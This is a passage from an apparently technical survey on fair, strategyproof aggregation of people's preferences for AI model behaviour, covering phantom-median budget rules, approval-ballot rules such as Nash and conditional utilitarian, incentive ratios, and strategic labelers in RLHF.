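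Freeman and colleagues therefore ask for *proportionality*. If each person wants the whole budget to go to a single option, each option's share must equal the fraction of people who want it. The requirement is weak because it doesn't apply if even one person wants a mixture.

### Two options: medians with phantom voters

With two options, each person's ideal is a single number, the share of the first option. Taking the median of these numbers is strategyproof, as it is for other choices along a line, because a lie can only move the result further from the liar's ideal.

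Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 how to build other strategyproof rules from this one. The designer adds n + 1 fixed numbers, called *phantoms*, to the n reports and takes the median of all 2n + 1 numbers. The argument for honesty still holds because the phantoms do not depend on what people report.

Spacing the phantoms evenly, at 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, makes the rule proportional. With three people, the phantoms are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If two people want only the first option and one wants only the second, the reports and phantoms together are 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1, and the median is 2/3.

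If the three ideals are instead 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the median is still 2/3. The person with an ideal of 0.5 cannot lower it by reporting 0. The average would be 0.8, and the same lie would lower it to 0.63.

This *uniform phantom* rule is the only continuous rule for two options that is both strategyproof and proportional, and it is also efficient. (A rule is continuous if small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the outcome.) *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) proves this assuming only that a person's utility falls as the outcome moves away from their ideal in either direction, so people need not judge outcomes by total distance. A developer who only has to balance the case for and the case against therefore needs no further assumption about how people judge imperfect mixtures.

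### Three or more options: moving phantoms

Taking a separate median for each option no longer works with three options, because the medians may not add up to 1. If three people each want a different option and nothing else, the ordinary median for every option is 0. (Kleine Buening and colleagues can use separate medians in RLHF because the quantities they combine have no fixed total.)

Freeman and colleagues solve this by moving the phantoms. All n + 1 phantoms start at 0 and rise towards 1 along paths that the designer fixes in advance. At each moment, the rule computes each option's median from the reported shares for that option and the current phantoms. These medians can only rise, and the rule stops when they add up to 1.

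In the version called *independent markets*, the phantoms are at 0, t, 2t and so on up to nt, each capped at 1. Suppose two people's ideals for options a, b and c are (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). With two reports and three phantoms for each option, each median is the middle of five numbers.

| Phantoms | Median for a | Median for b | Median for c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
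| 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the five numbers for a are 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and those for b are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The rule stops at this row and returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

People's reports affect where the phantoms stop, so it is not obvious that honesty is still optimal. The first person would like more of a and could try reporting (1, 0, 0). With the phantoms held in place, this lie lowers b's median from 0.2 to 0, which moves it 0.2 away from that person's ideal. The medians then add up to only 0.8, so the phantoms rise further and a's median goes from 0.6 to 0.8. The result is (0.8, 0, 0.2), whose total distance from the person's ideal is 0.4, the same as with an honest report.

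The proof that every moving-phantom rule is strategyproof follows the same two steps. With the phantoms fixed, a lie can only push medians away from the liar's ideal. The phantoms then move just enough to restore the total to 1, which can bring the outcome closer to that ideal by at most the distance the first step added. The proof relies on measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences, so it doesn't apply to every way of judging a mixture.

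The independent markets mechanism can also work without phantoms. Each person gets one credit per option and spends as much of it on that option as they like, and each option's share is proportional to the total spent on it. In the example, the first person could spend a full credit on a, two thirds on b and nothing on c, while the second does the same with b and c swapped. The totals are 2, 2/3 and 2/3, which gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) again. Freeman and colleagues prove that the game's only equilibrium outcome is the one the mechanism selects.

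Independent markets is proportional but not efficient. Both people in the example want a to have 80%, but the rule gives it only 60%. The mixture (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would halve each person's total distance from their ideal. Other phantom paths can fix this inefficiency when there are only two people. But if the rule must work for any number of people and options, the only efficient moving-phantom rule raises the phantoms one at a time. This rule minimises the summed distance, and it gives a bare majority everything.

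### How far honest rules stray from the average

Proportionality barely constrains a rule when people want mixtures, so Caragiannis and colleagues use a broader measure, the largest total distance, over all possible reports, between the rule's outcome and the average of the reports.

With two options, the uniform phantom rule's result is never more than 1/2 from the average, and no strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller distance. The distance reaches 1/2 in an ordinary case, when half the people want an even split and half want only the first option. The average is then (0.75, 0.25), but the rule returns (0.5, 0.5), so a quarter of the model's answers differ from what averaging would give.

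With three options, the worst-case distance between the independent markets result and the average is at least 0.686. Caragiannis and colleagues designed a rule whose upper phantoms begin to rise before the lower ones, and a computer-aided proof shows that its result is always within 2/3 + 0.00001 of the average. They also proved that no moving-phantom rule for m options can guarantee a distance below 1 − 1/m, which is 2/3 for three options.

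This left open whether a different kind of strategyproof rule could stay closer to the average. de Berg and colleagues showed that other kinds exist. One of their rules runs a particular moving-phantom rule, then cuts any option's share above a set threshold, such as 60%, back to the threshold and spreads the excess evenly over the other options. But they also proved that the limit of 1 − 1/m applies to every strategyproof rule that is continuous and treats all people alike and all options alike.

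The limit for any single option is half as large. With ten viewpoints, some reports make every such rule put at least one viewpoint's share 45 percentage points away from the average.

The known rules can do much worse than this limit when there are many options. For both independent markets and the three-option rule, the worst-case distance approaches 2 as the number of options grows, so the outcome can barely overlap with the average. A developer who wants meaningful guarantees should therefore ask about a few broad viewpoints instead of dozens of narrow ones.

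A stricter kind of proportionality lets each of n people direct 1/n of the mixture, provided that none of it goes to an option whose share of the mixture exceeds that person's ideal. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) proves that no strategyproof rule that treats options alike can always produce such a mixture. One strategyproof rule that treats options differently always does, but it covers only two people and three options.

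### Budgets that come in whole units

A model can give a viewpoint any percentage of its answers, but some budgets can be divided only into whole units, such as three places in a list of perspectives or ten specialised models to release. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) studies budgets of this kind.

What can be achieved depends on what people may report. If they must also report whole units, moving-phantom rules remain strategyproof as long as the phantoms rise one unit at a time, separately for each option. Some of these rules are also proportional, up to rounding, when each person wants only one option. Running the independent markets rule and then rounding its result with the standard methods for allocating parliamentary seats is not strategyproof.

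Moving phantoms cannot give minorities stronger guarantees. Suppose two people must divide two places among four viewpoints. One wants the first two viewpoints to get a place each, and the other wants the same for the last two. A fair list would include at least one viewpoint from each person's pair. But moving phantoms treat each viewpoint separately and do not take into account which requests came from the same person, so under some tie-breaking rules both places go to one person's viewpoints.

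*Justified representation*, a standard from approval voting, would prevent this. With b places and n people, it requires that in any group of at least n/b people whose ideal mixtures all include the same viewpoint, at least one person gets a place for a viewpoint they want. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule that treats people alike can always meet this standard. They found the contradiction by computer search, with three people, four viewpoints and three places, and the proof they extracted from it compares 45 sets of reports.

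If people may report fractions but the outcome must be in whole units, every strategyproof rule that can produce every possible division is a dictatorship, except in the trivial case of two options and one unit. Fractional reports let people express so many different rankings of the possible divisions that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

A developer with a large budget can still keep the gain from lying small by rounding each report to whole units and then using moving phantoms. With m options, a lie then reduces the total distance between a person's ideal mixture and the outcome by at most m units. If the budget is 1,000 example answers spread over four viewpoints, a lie reduces that distance by at most 4, and the distance can be as large as 2,000. With only three places to fill, the bound is too large relative to the possible distance to be useful.

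### Efficiency, honesty and proportionality

The independent markets rule is strategyproof and proportional but not efficient. Minimising the summed distance is also strategyproof, and it is efficient but not proportional. Brandt and colleagues prove that if people judge mixtures by total distance from their ideal, no rule is strategyproof, efficient and proportional when there are at least three people and three options. This holds even for rules that are not continuous or that treat people or options differently.

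Their proof uses three people and options a, b and c. Person 2 always wants only b.

| Person 1's ideal | Person 3's ideal | Outcome (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| half a, half b | only c | must be (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) |
| only a | half b, half c | must be (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) |
| half a, half b | half b, half c | impossible |

To derive the first outcome, suppose person 1 had reported wanting only a. Each person would then want a single option, and proportionality would require each option to get a third. Person 1 must not gain by making that report, and someone who truly wants only a must not gain by imitating person 1. Similar comparisons with reports closer to b, together with efficiency, leave (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) as the only possible outcome. The outcome in the second row is its mirror image.

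In the last row, person 1 could claim to want only a and get the outcome in the second row, which is at a total distance of 1/3 from their ideal. An honest report must get them at least as close, which is possible only if c gets at most 1/6. But person 3 could claim to want only c and get the outcome in the first row, also 1/3 from their ideal. For an honest report to get person 3 at least as close, c must get at least 1/3.

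The same impossibility holds if people judge a mixture only by the option whose share is furthest from their ideal. Brandt and colleagues conjecture that it also holds for a family of distance measures between this one and the previous one, including ordinary straight-line distance.

### Judging a mixture by its worst-served viewpoint

The impossibility disappears if people judge mixtures by ratios instead of distances. For each option a person wants, the ratio is the share it gets divided by the share they wanted. Their *Leontief utility* is the smallest of these ratios. It is 1 for their ideal mixture and 0 for any mixture that leaves out something they want.

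The *Nash product rule* chooses the mixture that maximises the product of these utilities. For the ideals (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), it returns (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

| Mixture | Each person's total distance | Each person's smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), from independent markets | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the average | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), from the Nash product rule | 0.33 | 0.83 |

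The average is better than the independent markets outcome for both people if they care about total distance, and worse for both if they care about the smallest ratio.

Brandt and colleagues prove that with Leontief utilities, the Nash product rule is the only continuous rule that satisfies two conditions. One of them, *group-strategyproofness*, is stronger than ordinary strategyproofness because it requires that no group can misreport together so that some members gain and none lose.

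The second condition, *core fair share*, protects groups of every size. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population and controls 30% of the mixture. Core fair share requires that the group cannot use its 30% in a way guaranteed, whatever others do with the remaining 70%, to make some members better off than under the rule and none worse off. (For Leontief utilities, this is equivalent to a weaker version in which every member must gain.) Each of n people therefore gets at least 1/n of every share they asked for. Core fair share also implies efficiency and proportionality, so the Nash product rule has all three properties that conflict under total distance.

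People cannot gain by lying here, although they can under Nash welfare in many other settings, even without money. One reason is that people report only an ideal mixture, which fixes their whole utility function, so they cannot separately exaggerate how strongly they feel or how badly off they are. Another is that a person gains only if every option currently at their smallest ratio gets a larger share. The rule in effect divides the mixture into n equal parts, one for each person, and allocates each part only to options at that person's smallest ratio. In the example, the first person's half is split into 1/3 for a and 1/6 for b. Shifting some of it from b to a would leave that person with too little b.

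If people break ties by the second-smallest ratio, then the third-smallest, and so on, ordinary strategyproofness is enough to single out the Nash product rule. It is not known whether ordinary strategyproofness is enough without this tie-breaking, or whether other rules would qualify if continuity were not required. With only two options, the Nash product rule gives the same result as the uniform phantom rule.

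### Which utility model fits views about a model?

A developer with three or more viewpoints has to guess how people judge imperfect mixtures, because a rule that is safe under one assumption can reward lying under another. The first person in the example, with an ideal of (0.8, 0.2, 0), has a profitable lie under either rule if the developer guesses wrong:

- Under independent markets, reporting (0.82, 0.18, 0) changes the outcome to (0.62, 0.18, 0.2). This raises the person's smallest ratio from 0.75 to 0.775.
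- Under the Nash product rule, reporting (0.76, 0.24, 0) changes the outcome to about (0.64, 0.20, 0.16). This lowers the person's total distance from 0.333 to 0.323.

Both gains are small, but they show that the guarantees depend on the assumption. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) notes that papers on budgets make different assumptions here.

Brandt and colleagues argue for ratios when it matters that every option is represented. If someone wants three countries to get 10%, 40% and 50% of the time at a conference, a schedule of 0%, 45% and 55% is at a total distance of only 0.2 from that ideal, even though the first country gets no time. The same argument applies to a chatbot that never mentions a minority's view. A person who wanted that view in 10% of answers might well care more about its absence than about an equally large error in a dominant view's share.

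But Leontief utility takes this to an extreme. Someone who wants 99% mainstream answers and 1% from a fringe school of thought would have to consider a model that omits the fringe no better than one that presents only the fringe. Few people are likely to feel that way. Total distance seems more realistic for small deviations among well-represented views, and ratios when a view is close to disappearing.

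Neither model suits people who care only about the answers they personally receive. They judge each answer separately, so their ideal is to get their favourite viewpoint every time. Averaging the reported favourites is then random dictatorship, which is strategyproof. An advocacy group that cares about what the public hears is more likely to want a particular mixture. The same chatbot may serve both kinds of people. Picking one person at random and permanently adopting that person's ideal mixture would give neither kind a reason to lie, but everyone else's reports would then have no effect. With only two options, the uniform phantom rule is strategyproof for both kinds and takes everyone's reports into account.

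The developer must also decide which viewpoints people can ask for. Both independent markets and the Nash product rule give some share to any option that even one person wants, including viewpoints that most people would consider dangerous. Halpern and colleagues address a similar problem by removing reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, and they prove that this reduces calibration by only a limited amount. Under a budget rule, the simplest safeguard is to fix the list of acceptable viewpoints before anyone reports, since a list that depends on the reports would give people a new reason to misreport.

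## Fair rules on approval ballots

In budget aggregation, people report exact percentages. A developer could ask for much less by having each person list only the behaviours they find acceptable. The rule then sets how often the model uses each behaviour. A person's utility is the share of the model's answers that follow behaviours they approve, so it lies between 0 and 1.

On an *approval ballot*, each person lists the behaviours they find acceptable. *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2003) introduced this model. The ballots don't record how strongly people feel, so nobody can exaggerate, but people can still lie by leaving off an acceptable behaviour or adding an unacceptable one.

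*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* uses an example with seven people and three behaviours. Two people approve only a, three approve a and b, one approves b and c, and one approves only c. Four rules treat them very differently:

- The *utilitarian rule* always uses the behaviour with the most approvals.
- The *conditional utilitarian rule* gives each of n people control of 1/n of the mixture. Each person's part goes to whichever of their approved behaviours has the most approvals overall.
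- The *Nash rule* maximises the product of utilities.
- The *egalitarian rule* maximises the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on.

| Rule | Mixture of a, b, c | Utility: only a | Utility: a and b | Utility: b and c | Utility: only c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Conditional utilitarian | 71%, 14%, 14% | 71% | 86% | 29% | 14% |
| Nash | 67%, 8%, 25% | 67% | 75% | 33% | 25% |
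| Egalitarian | 50%, 0%, 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### Three fair-share standards

*Positive share* requires only that everyone get more than zero. The utilitarian rule fails it here, because two of the seven people get nothing.

*Group fair share* requires that, for any group of people, the behaviours that at least one member approves get a total share at least equal to the group's fraction of the population. The egalitarian rule fails this test, since five of the seven people (71%) approve a, but a and b together get only 50%. The rule ignores how many people cast each ballot, so if 99 people approved only a and one person approved only c, it would still split the mixture evenly. A mixture satisfies group fair share exactly when one can divide it into n equal parts, one per person, so that each part contains only behaviours that person approves. The conditional utilitarian rule builds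 its mixture this way.

Aziz and colleagues proposed a stronger standard, *average fair share*, in *Fair mixing*. If everyone in a group approves some common behaviour, the group's average utility must be at least its fraction of the population. The two people who approve c make up 29% of the population, but under the conditional utilitarian rule their average utility is only 21%, because one of them also approves b, which is more popular, and that person's part goes to b. The Nash rule gives the pair an average of just over 29%, and it is the only commonly studied rule that always satisfies average fair share.

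### Honesty, efficiency and a positive share

On approval ballots, the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of utilities, is strategyproof without payments. Leaving off an acceptable behaviour only makes it less likely to win, and adding an unacceptable one only makes that one more likely to win. The rule is also efficient, but it can leave minorities with nothing.

The conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof too. A person's own part always goes to behaviours they approve, and they attract the most of other people's parts to those behaviours by voting honestly. The same reasoning applies to an organisation that fills in many ballots for people with identical views. But the rule is not always efficient.

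Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong suspected that no rule could be strategyproof and efficient and also give everyone a positive share. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues first published a proof in 2021 and present it in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (2023). The proof applies whenever there are at least six people and four behaviours. If the rule must also treat all people alike and all behaviours alike, five people are enough and the proof is short.

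| Person | Honest ballots | Ballots after person 5 lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a |
| 2 | a, c | a, c |
| 3 | a, d | a, d |
| 4 | b, c | b, c |
| 5 | a, b | b, d |

With honest ballots, swapping the names of b and c only swaps the ballots of persons 2 and 5, so b and c must get equal shares. Person 4 approves only b and c and needs a positive share, so both shares are positive. Person 5 does not approve c and therefore ends up with less than 100%.

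After the lie, c and d are interchangeable. Suppose each got 5%. Judging by the ballots, moving c's 5% to a and d's 5% to b would help person 1 and leave persons 2 to 5 as well off as before. An efficient rule must therefore give c and d nothing. The whole mixture goes to a and b, the two behaviours person 5 really approves, so person 5 benefits from lying.

Without the symmetry assumptions, Brandl and colleagues needed a computer search to find a proof, which goes through 386 sets of ballots. The theorem holds even if the rule only has to deter lies that raise a voter's utility from zero to a positive amount or from less than 100% to exactly 100%.

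The right-hand column also shows that the conditional utilitarian rule can miss a mixture that is better for someone and worse for nobody. If those ballots are honest, the rule gives 60% to a, 20% to b, and 10% each to c and d. A mixture of 70% a and 30% b would raise person 1's utility from 60% to 70% without lowering anyone else's. In the worst case, another mixture could multiply everyone's utility by a factor that grows with the cube root of the number of people. The bound in *Fair mixing* limits this factor to about 3.7 for 1,000 people.

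Honesty, efficiency and group fair share are sometimes compatible. The same paper proves that the conditional utilitarian rule is always efficient when there are at most three behaviours or at most four people. It is also efficient when the behaviours lie on a line and each person approves an unbroken stretch of it. A developer who asks people which levels of caution they would accept could therefore have all three properties, if each person accepts an unbroken range of levels.

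### How much a lie can gain

Outside those cases, a developer who wants efficiency and a positive share for everyone has to tolerate some lying. The *incentive ratio* is the largest factor by which misreporting can increase anyone's utility, over all possible ballots. A ratio of 1 means the rule is strategyproof.

In the seven-person example, the egalitarian rule gives a and c half the mixture each. Suppose the person who approves b and c leaves c off their ballot. Each behaviour is then the only one approved on at least one ballot, so the rule gives each a third. The liar still benefits from c, so their true utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a factor of 4/3.

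This lie fails if the developer can withhold behaviours from people who did not approve them. The liar would get only b, a third of the time, instead of b or c half the time. Aziz and colleagues prove in *Fair mixing* that the egalitarian rule is always strategyproof under such exclusion. A chatbot could enforce the exclusion by refusing to give users the kinds of answer they did not approve, but that would not deter an advocacy group that cares about what other people read.

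Without exclusion, the egalitarian rule's incentive ratio grows in proportion to the number of behaviours. In one case with 16 people and ten behaviours, a person can go from 25% to 100% by reporting only one of their approvals. The ratio cannot exceed the number of behaviours. With ten behaviours, for example, an equal mix gives everyone at least 10%, and nobody can get more than 100%.

For two other rules, the ratio grows with the number of people, which makes them worse for a system with many users. One is the *maximum payment rule*. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) recommend it in *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* because it is simpler than the Nash rule. They object that Nash shares are hard to check by hand and that a behaviour's share can fall when one more person approves it. The maximum payment rule takes the behaviour with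 the most approvals, gives it the parts of everyone who approves it, removes those people and repeats with those who remain. Despite its name, the rule involves no money.

Suppose 48 people approve b and c, three approve a and b, 47 approve only a, and two approve only c.

| | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| One of the two c supporters also approves a | 51% | 0% | 49% |

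The extra approval ties a with b at 51 approvals, and a wins the tie. This uses up the parts belonging to a's supporters. All the remaining voters approve c, so the liar's utility rises from 2% to 49%.

The *fair utilitarian rule* has the same weakness in theory. It also starts with the most approved behaviour. It then increases the weight of people whose parts have not yet been assigned, until another behaviour reaches the original top score. This makes the rule efficient, and it satisfies group fair share.

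### Why the Nash rule at most doubles anyone's utility

The bound of 2 for the Nash rule holds for any number of people and behaviours. The proof combines two facts that also underlie the partial allocation mechanism for private goods.

Under proportional fairness, people's percentage gains and losses from leaving the honest Nash mixture add up to zero or less. So if a liar gained more than 100%, the other people's percentage losses, minus any gains, would have to add up to more than 100%.

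But one ballot cannot do that much damage. Whatever a person reports, the product of the other people's utilities is at least 1/e of the highest product they could reach without that person, so a lie leaves it at no less than 1/e of its honest level. The total of the n − 1 other people's percentage losses, minus any gains, is largest when they all keep the same fraction of their utility. That fraction is at least e^(−1/(n−1)), which is greater than 1 − 1/(n−1), so the total is less than 100%.

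This argument requires only that utilities are never negative and are *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two outcomes is worth at least the corresponding average of their values. The bound therefore holds beyond approval ballots, including when people report how strongly they feel and value a mixture at its average reward, or when they judge it by its worst-served viewpoint. It also applies to groups, so no group can coordinate its reports so that every member more than doubles their utility.

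The bound holds only if the model is free to mix behaviours. Suppose instead that it must choose either a or b. Behaviour a is worth 1 to person 1 and 100 to person 2, and b is worth 101 to person 1 and 1 to person 2. The Nash rule picks b, because its product is 101 and a's is 100. Person 2 can get a by reporting half of b's true value, which multiplies their utility by 100. The bound also means little if the developer chose the zero point of people's rewards by convention.

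### Why fair rules cannot do better

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* proves that no rule that satisfies average fair share has an incentive ratio below 2. Suppose there are 20 people and four behaviours, x, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Nine people approve only x, eight approve all three y behaviours, and the other three each approve x and a different one of the y behaviours.

The eight are entitled to an average utility of 40%, so the y behaviours must get at least 40% between them. One of the three, say y₁, gets at most a third of that total. The other two therefore get at least 27% of the mixture, so the person who approves x and y₁ has a utility of at most 73%.

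If this person leaves x off their ballot, nine ballots list y₁ and the other 11 list x, so average fair share entitles the two groups to average utilities of at least 45% and 55%. The only mixture that satisfies both puts 45% on y₁ and 55% on x. The liar actually approves both behaviours, so their utility is 100%, at least 1.36 times what they get by reporting honestly. With 100 y behaviours and about 20,000 people, the same construction gives a factor of 1.97.

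Weakening the fairness requirement does not obviously help. The limit of 2 also applies to efficient rules that satisfy only group fair share, if they treat all people alike, treat all behaviours alike, and keep the same mixture when an unused behaviour disappears from every ballot.

It also applies to every rule that maximises the sum of a strictly concave function of people's utilities, including all the compromises between the sum and Nash welfare in the family described earlier. Maximising the plain sum is strategyproof, but maximising the sum of utilities raised to the power 0.99 has an incentive ratio of at least 2.

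A developer can get the ratio below 2 by mostly ignoring the ballots, but the resulting rule does poorly on fairness and efficiency. With ten behaviours, a rule that follows the Nash mixture for one answer in 11 and picks a behaviour at random for the rest has a ratio between 1.2 and 1.33.

### How often lying pays

Worst cases may be rare, so the same paper also tests the rules on simulated ballots. For each population size from 10 to 100, it generates 1,000 sets of ballots over ten behaviours in each of three ways. In the first, each person has an independent 30% chance of approving each behaviour. In the second, people and behaviours are points in a ball, and people approve the behaviours near them. In the third, people's rankings vary around a common ranking, and each person approves some number of their top-ranked behaviours. The simulation then tries every possible lie by every person.

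| Rule | Sets of ballots where someone could gain (100 people) | Average gain of the best-placed liar (100 people) | Largest gain found (any size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100% | 11% to 18% | 64% |
| Egalitarian | 97% to 100% | 73% to 74% | 261% |
| Fair utilitarian | 70% to 92% | 10% to 17% | 600% |
| Maximum payment | 89% to 99% | 29% to 152% | 3,600% |

The ranges cover the three ways of generating ballots. The averages describe only the person with the most to gain in each set of ballots, so a typical person would gain less. That person also knows everyone else's ballot and picks the best of about 1,000 possible lies.

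The fair utilitarian rule was manipulable less often than the Nash rule, and the average gains from lying were similar or lower, even though its theoretical ratio grows with the population. A developer who can do without average fair share might reasonably prefer it, though its rare failures are much larger. The evidence is limited because the ballots are artificial and trying every lie was too slow with more people or behaviours.

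### Is a bounded gain good enough?

The case for tolerating a ratio of 2 is that lying takes effort. A person has to learn what others will report and work out which lie would help, and a gain of 10% or 15% may not be worth the trouble. This seems right for thousands of users who each fill in one ballot and have little at stake. Researchers have proposed similar compromises for RLHF.

The argument is weaker if useful lies are easy to guess. In *Funding Public Projects*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) point out that under the Nash rule, people can gain by hiding their approval of popular projects. The rule then counts them as badly served and gives more to the other projects they approve. Anyone with a rough idea of what is popular can try this, although it can backfire. Somebody could gain by lying in almost every simulated case, so a developer using the Nash rule cannot tell people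 that honesty is in their interest, whereas one using the conditional utilitarian rule could.

Limiting how much a liar can gain also does not limit how much the lie harms others. In the seven-person example, if the person who approves b and c again leaves c off, this time under the Nash rule, the mixture changes from 67%, 8% and 25% to 57%, 29% and 14%. The liar's utility rises by 29%, while the person who approves only c loses 43% of theirs.

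The two facts behind the bound of 2 also limit, though loosely, how much a single liar can harm others. If the liar does not lose by lying, the ratios of the other people's utilities to their levels under honest reporting must have a product of at least 1/e and a sum of at most n − 1. Nobody else can therefore lose more than about 84% of their utility.

People who misreport together can harm others a lot while gaining little themselves. If the three people who approve *a* and *b* all leave *a* off their ballots, the Nash mixture becomes 29% *a*, 54% *b* and 18% *c*. Each of the three gains about 10%, and the two people who approve only *a* lose 57%. An organisation that reports for a large bloc could easily find a 10% gain worth the effort.

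The Nash rule still guarantees honest people a minimum. Average fair share applies to the ballots as cast, so if all members of an honest group approve a common behaviour, the share going to behaviours they approve averages at least the group's fraction of the population, whatever others report. For the two people who approve only a, that minimum is 29%, which is exactly what the three liars leave them.

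If organised blocs will report, the conditional utilitarian rule is probably the safer choice. The three would gain nothing from the same lie, because they would get 86% either way. But small groups with a shared preference may get less than average fair share would give them, and the mixture may waste some utility once there are four or more behaviours.

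## Training on preference labels without payments

Unlike approval ballots, comparison labels can reveal how strongly people feel. If a labeler labels enough comparisons, a developer can estimate how much weight that person puts on each feature of an answer. Training methods that use these weights give labelers a reason to exaggerate them.

Two studies examine what a developer can do about strategic reporting without payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how much welfare a strategyproof method may have to give up, and they propose a training method based on medians. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a class of strategyproof rules and apply one to data on real choices. The papers seem to disagree about whether RLHF is manipulable and how much welfare a strategyproof rule can lose.

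### Lies that steer the policy

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, k labelers each label n fixed comparisons. A labeler's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and each labeler's weights are private. Labels are noisy, but less so when the gap in reward between the two answers is larger. A strategic labeler labels comparisons as if they had different weights.

The paper tests two methods for populations that disagree: MaxMin-RLHF and a version of Zhong and colleagues' multi-party RLHF that maximises the sum of rewards. It assumes there are enough labels to recover the reported weights exactly. Labeler 1 cares only about the first of two features but pretends to dislike the second.

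| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0) |
| Labeler 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2 in the sum example, weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Labeler 2 in the max-min example, weights (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.375 |

With honest labels, a has the higher sum, 1 to 0.75. After the lie, b has the higher sum, 0.75 to 0.5, and labeler 1 gains 0.25. Max-min also switches from a to b, because a's lowest reported reward falls from 0.5 to 0. If the model can mix the two answers, max-min uses b 57% of the time after the lie, and labeler 1 still gains 0.14.

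A single liar can do far more damage than this. In a simplified version of the paper's example, ten labelers give feature 1 a weight of 1, an eleventh gives feature 2 a weight of 1, and nobody cares about feature 3. Answer a scores 0.9 on feature 1. Answer b scores 0.01 on feature 2 and 0.95 on feature 3. The total reward is 9 for a and 0.01 for b. If the eleventh labeler answers as though feature 3 had a weight of 10, b's reported total rises to 9.51 and b wins. The liar gains 0.01, and each of the other ten labelers loses their entire reward of 0.9.

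This lie works only if the eleventh labeler can claim a weight ten times larger than anyone's true weight. Rescaling each labeler's list of weights to the same length would prevent this lie but not the first one. If that length is 1, the false weights (1, −1) become (0.71, −0.71), and b still wins the sum by 0.53 to 0.5.

### Why honesty can cost a factor of k

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total reward. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Choosing the shared second choice gives a total reward of 9.9, while choosing any one labeler's favourite gives about 1, roughly a tenth as much.

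By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof method that can produce three or more answers must always pick the same labeler's favourite among them, so it gets a total of about 1. Random dictatorship does no better, because it also always picks some labeler's favourite.

Some other random rules do better in this example. The developer could pick a labeler at random and toss a coin between that labeler's top two answers. Nobody would gain by lying, and the shared answer would come up half the time. But if each labeler had two private favourites ahead of the shared answer, this rule would never choose it. Drawing from a longer list of top answers fails in the same way if each labeler has enough private favourites to fill the list.

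If rewards are never negative, random dictatorship guarantees 1/k of the optimum, so the bound is tight. The bound also relies on a wide range of preferences. In the example, every answer has its own feature, so even linear rewards let labelers value the answers in any way.

### Taking the median of each feature

To improve on 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the set of possible policies. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

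1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's own labels.
2. Find the range of weights around each estimate that fits the labels reasonably well.
3. Choose one set of weights from each labeler's range and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of choices.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it earns under any of these medians, and pick the policy with the highest score.

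The method assumes that the average features a policy can achieve form a box, or *hyperrectangle*, so the model can set each feature anywhere between its limits without affecting the others. The best policy for a given set of weights then maximises every feature with a positive weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each median weight matters, so if the weights are known, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, and nobody can gain by voting against their own preference.

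Without the box, people can manipulate the median even if the weights are known. Suppose the model must choose between two answers, each with its own feature.

| | Answer q | Answer r |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Labeler 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Labeler 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

The rule picks r. If labeler 1 claims q is worth 5, q's median rises to 5, and labeler 1 gets q instead. A box would have to include a policy that provides all of q and all of r at once, which is impossible here.

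The box therefore acts as a domain restriction under which what a labeler wants on one feature never depends on what the model does with another. But real features often conflict. For example, an answer can't be both as detailed as possible and as short as possible.

When the developer has to estimate the weights, honesty is only approximately optimal. If two answers differ by 1 on one feature alone, a labeler with a weight of 0.1 on that feature picks the better answer only 52% of the time. The estimated weight might therefore come out negative by chance, and the labeler can make this less likely by exaggerating the preference.

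With d features and n labels, the most a labeler can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so halving this bound takes four times as many labels. The bound also depends on how well the labeler's comparisons cover the features that any possible policy could produce. Its constant can be large, including a factor of about 150 if rewards can range from −5 to 5.

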